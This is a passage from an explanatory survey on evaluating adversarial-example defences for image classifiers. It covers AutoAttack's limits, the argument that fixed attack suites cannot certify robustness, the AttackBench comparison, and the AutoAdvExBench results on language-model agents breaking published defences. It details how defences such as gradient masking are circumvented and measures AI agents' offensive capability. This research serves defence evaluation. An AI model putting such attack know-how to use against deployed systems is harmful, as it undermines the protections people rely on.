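All four losses that Sheatsley and colleagues tested act on the network's output, so their study doesn't rank feature matching. They also tested only untargeted attacks, but expected target labels to leave the rankings much the same. That seems doubtful, because in Croce and Hein's tests the advantage of targeting varied from almost nothing to 12.5 points, depending on the defence.

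### What a fixed suite can and cannot settle

AutoAttack, the suite of four label attacks, covers some of this variety. Croce and Hein tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded against two of them, while attacks designed by hand broke both completely. Another of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, kept 20% accuracy under the Square attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, the accuracy of a similar adversarially trained network fell to 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many detectors, because its losses have no term for rejection.

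Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool will ever be enough. Their informal theorem is that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. In their example, an undefended network rounds its logits to very fine steps. Its labels hardly change, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't move. An attacker who estimates the slope from nearby queries still succeeds. An attacker who matches features from a layer before the rounding would also succeed, though a designer who knew this could round the features as well.

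The same argument applies to a standard feature-matching attack. Tramèr and colleagues ask readers not to copy their attacks as templates, and their findings support this advice. They report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, yet all thirteen defences they examined failed. Many of the papers proposing those defences had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier one.

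Attacks designed by hand are hard to compare. If one team spends a week attacking its own defence and another spends an afternoon, the two robust accuracies partly reflect effort. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on queries, counting both forward and backward passes. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that used the second library would therefore report higher robustness for the same network.

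A fixed suite of attacks, run from checked code, is better for ranking many similar defences, and it catches careless mistakes with little effort. But a claim that no perturbation within the budget succeeds also covers attacks outside the suite, so testing it properly requires trying to break that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues keep standard attacks as a sanity check, but would move those results to an appendix.

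### Language models as attackers

If adaptive attacks need an expert's time, an AI agent might do some of the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) to measure how well language models do it. They searched 612,495 papers for defences of image classifiers, narrowed these to 211 suitable ones with public code, and got the code for 46 of them to run. Some papers had several versions, so this gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear.

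The agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). It may also see the paper. It must return altered versions of the images within the budget, using any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the returned images is less than half its accuracy on the originals, so a program can check the result without analysing the attack method.

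General coding agents did badly, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided the task into four steps. The agent first gets the defence to run on an image, then makes it differentiable, then tries a single gradient step, and finally runs an iterative attack such as PGD. Of the 51 research implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step on 31, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11, so most of its failures came before it had a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

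Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported newer results in the conference version that July.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March version) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many of the research defences, so exercise scores predict performance on real research code poorly. The best score on research code rose from 21% to 37% in four months, though part of the rise may come from combining agents. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

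An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. In the March tests, no agent produced a working attack on Pang and colleagues' defence with fixed class centres, although PGD on the distance to each centre had removed nearly all its accuracy years earlier. The best agent lowered the accuracy of *Ensemble everything everywhere* only from 85.2% to 83.7%, while human researchers had brought their own trained copy down to 11%. The four steps lead the agent towards an ordinary gradient attack and do not prompt it to consider a feature loss. A success is easier to interpret, since anyone can measure the accuracy on the returned images, but Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that it may not count against the original defence, because some of their implementations are simplified or use poor settings.
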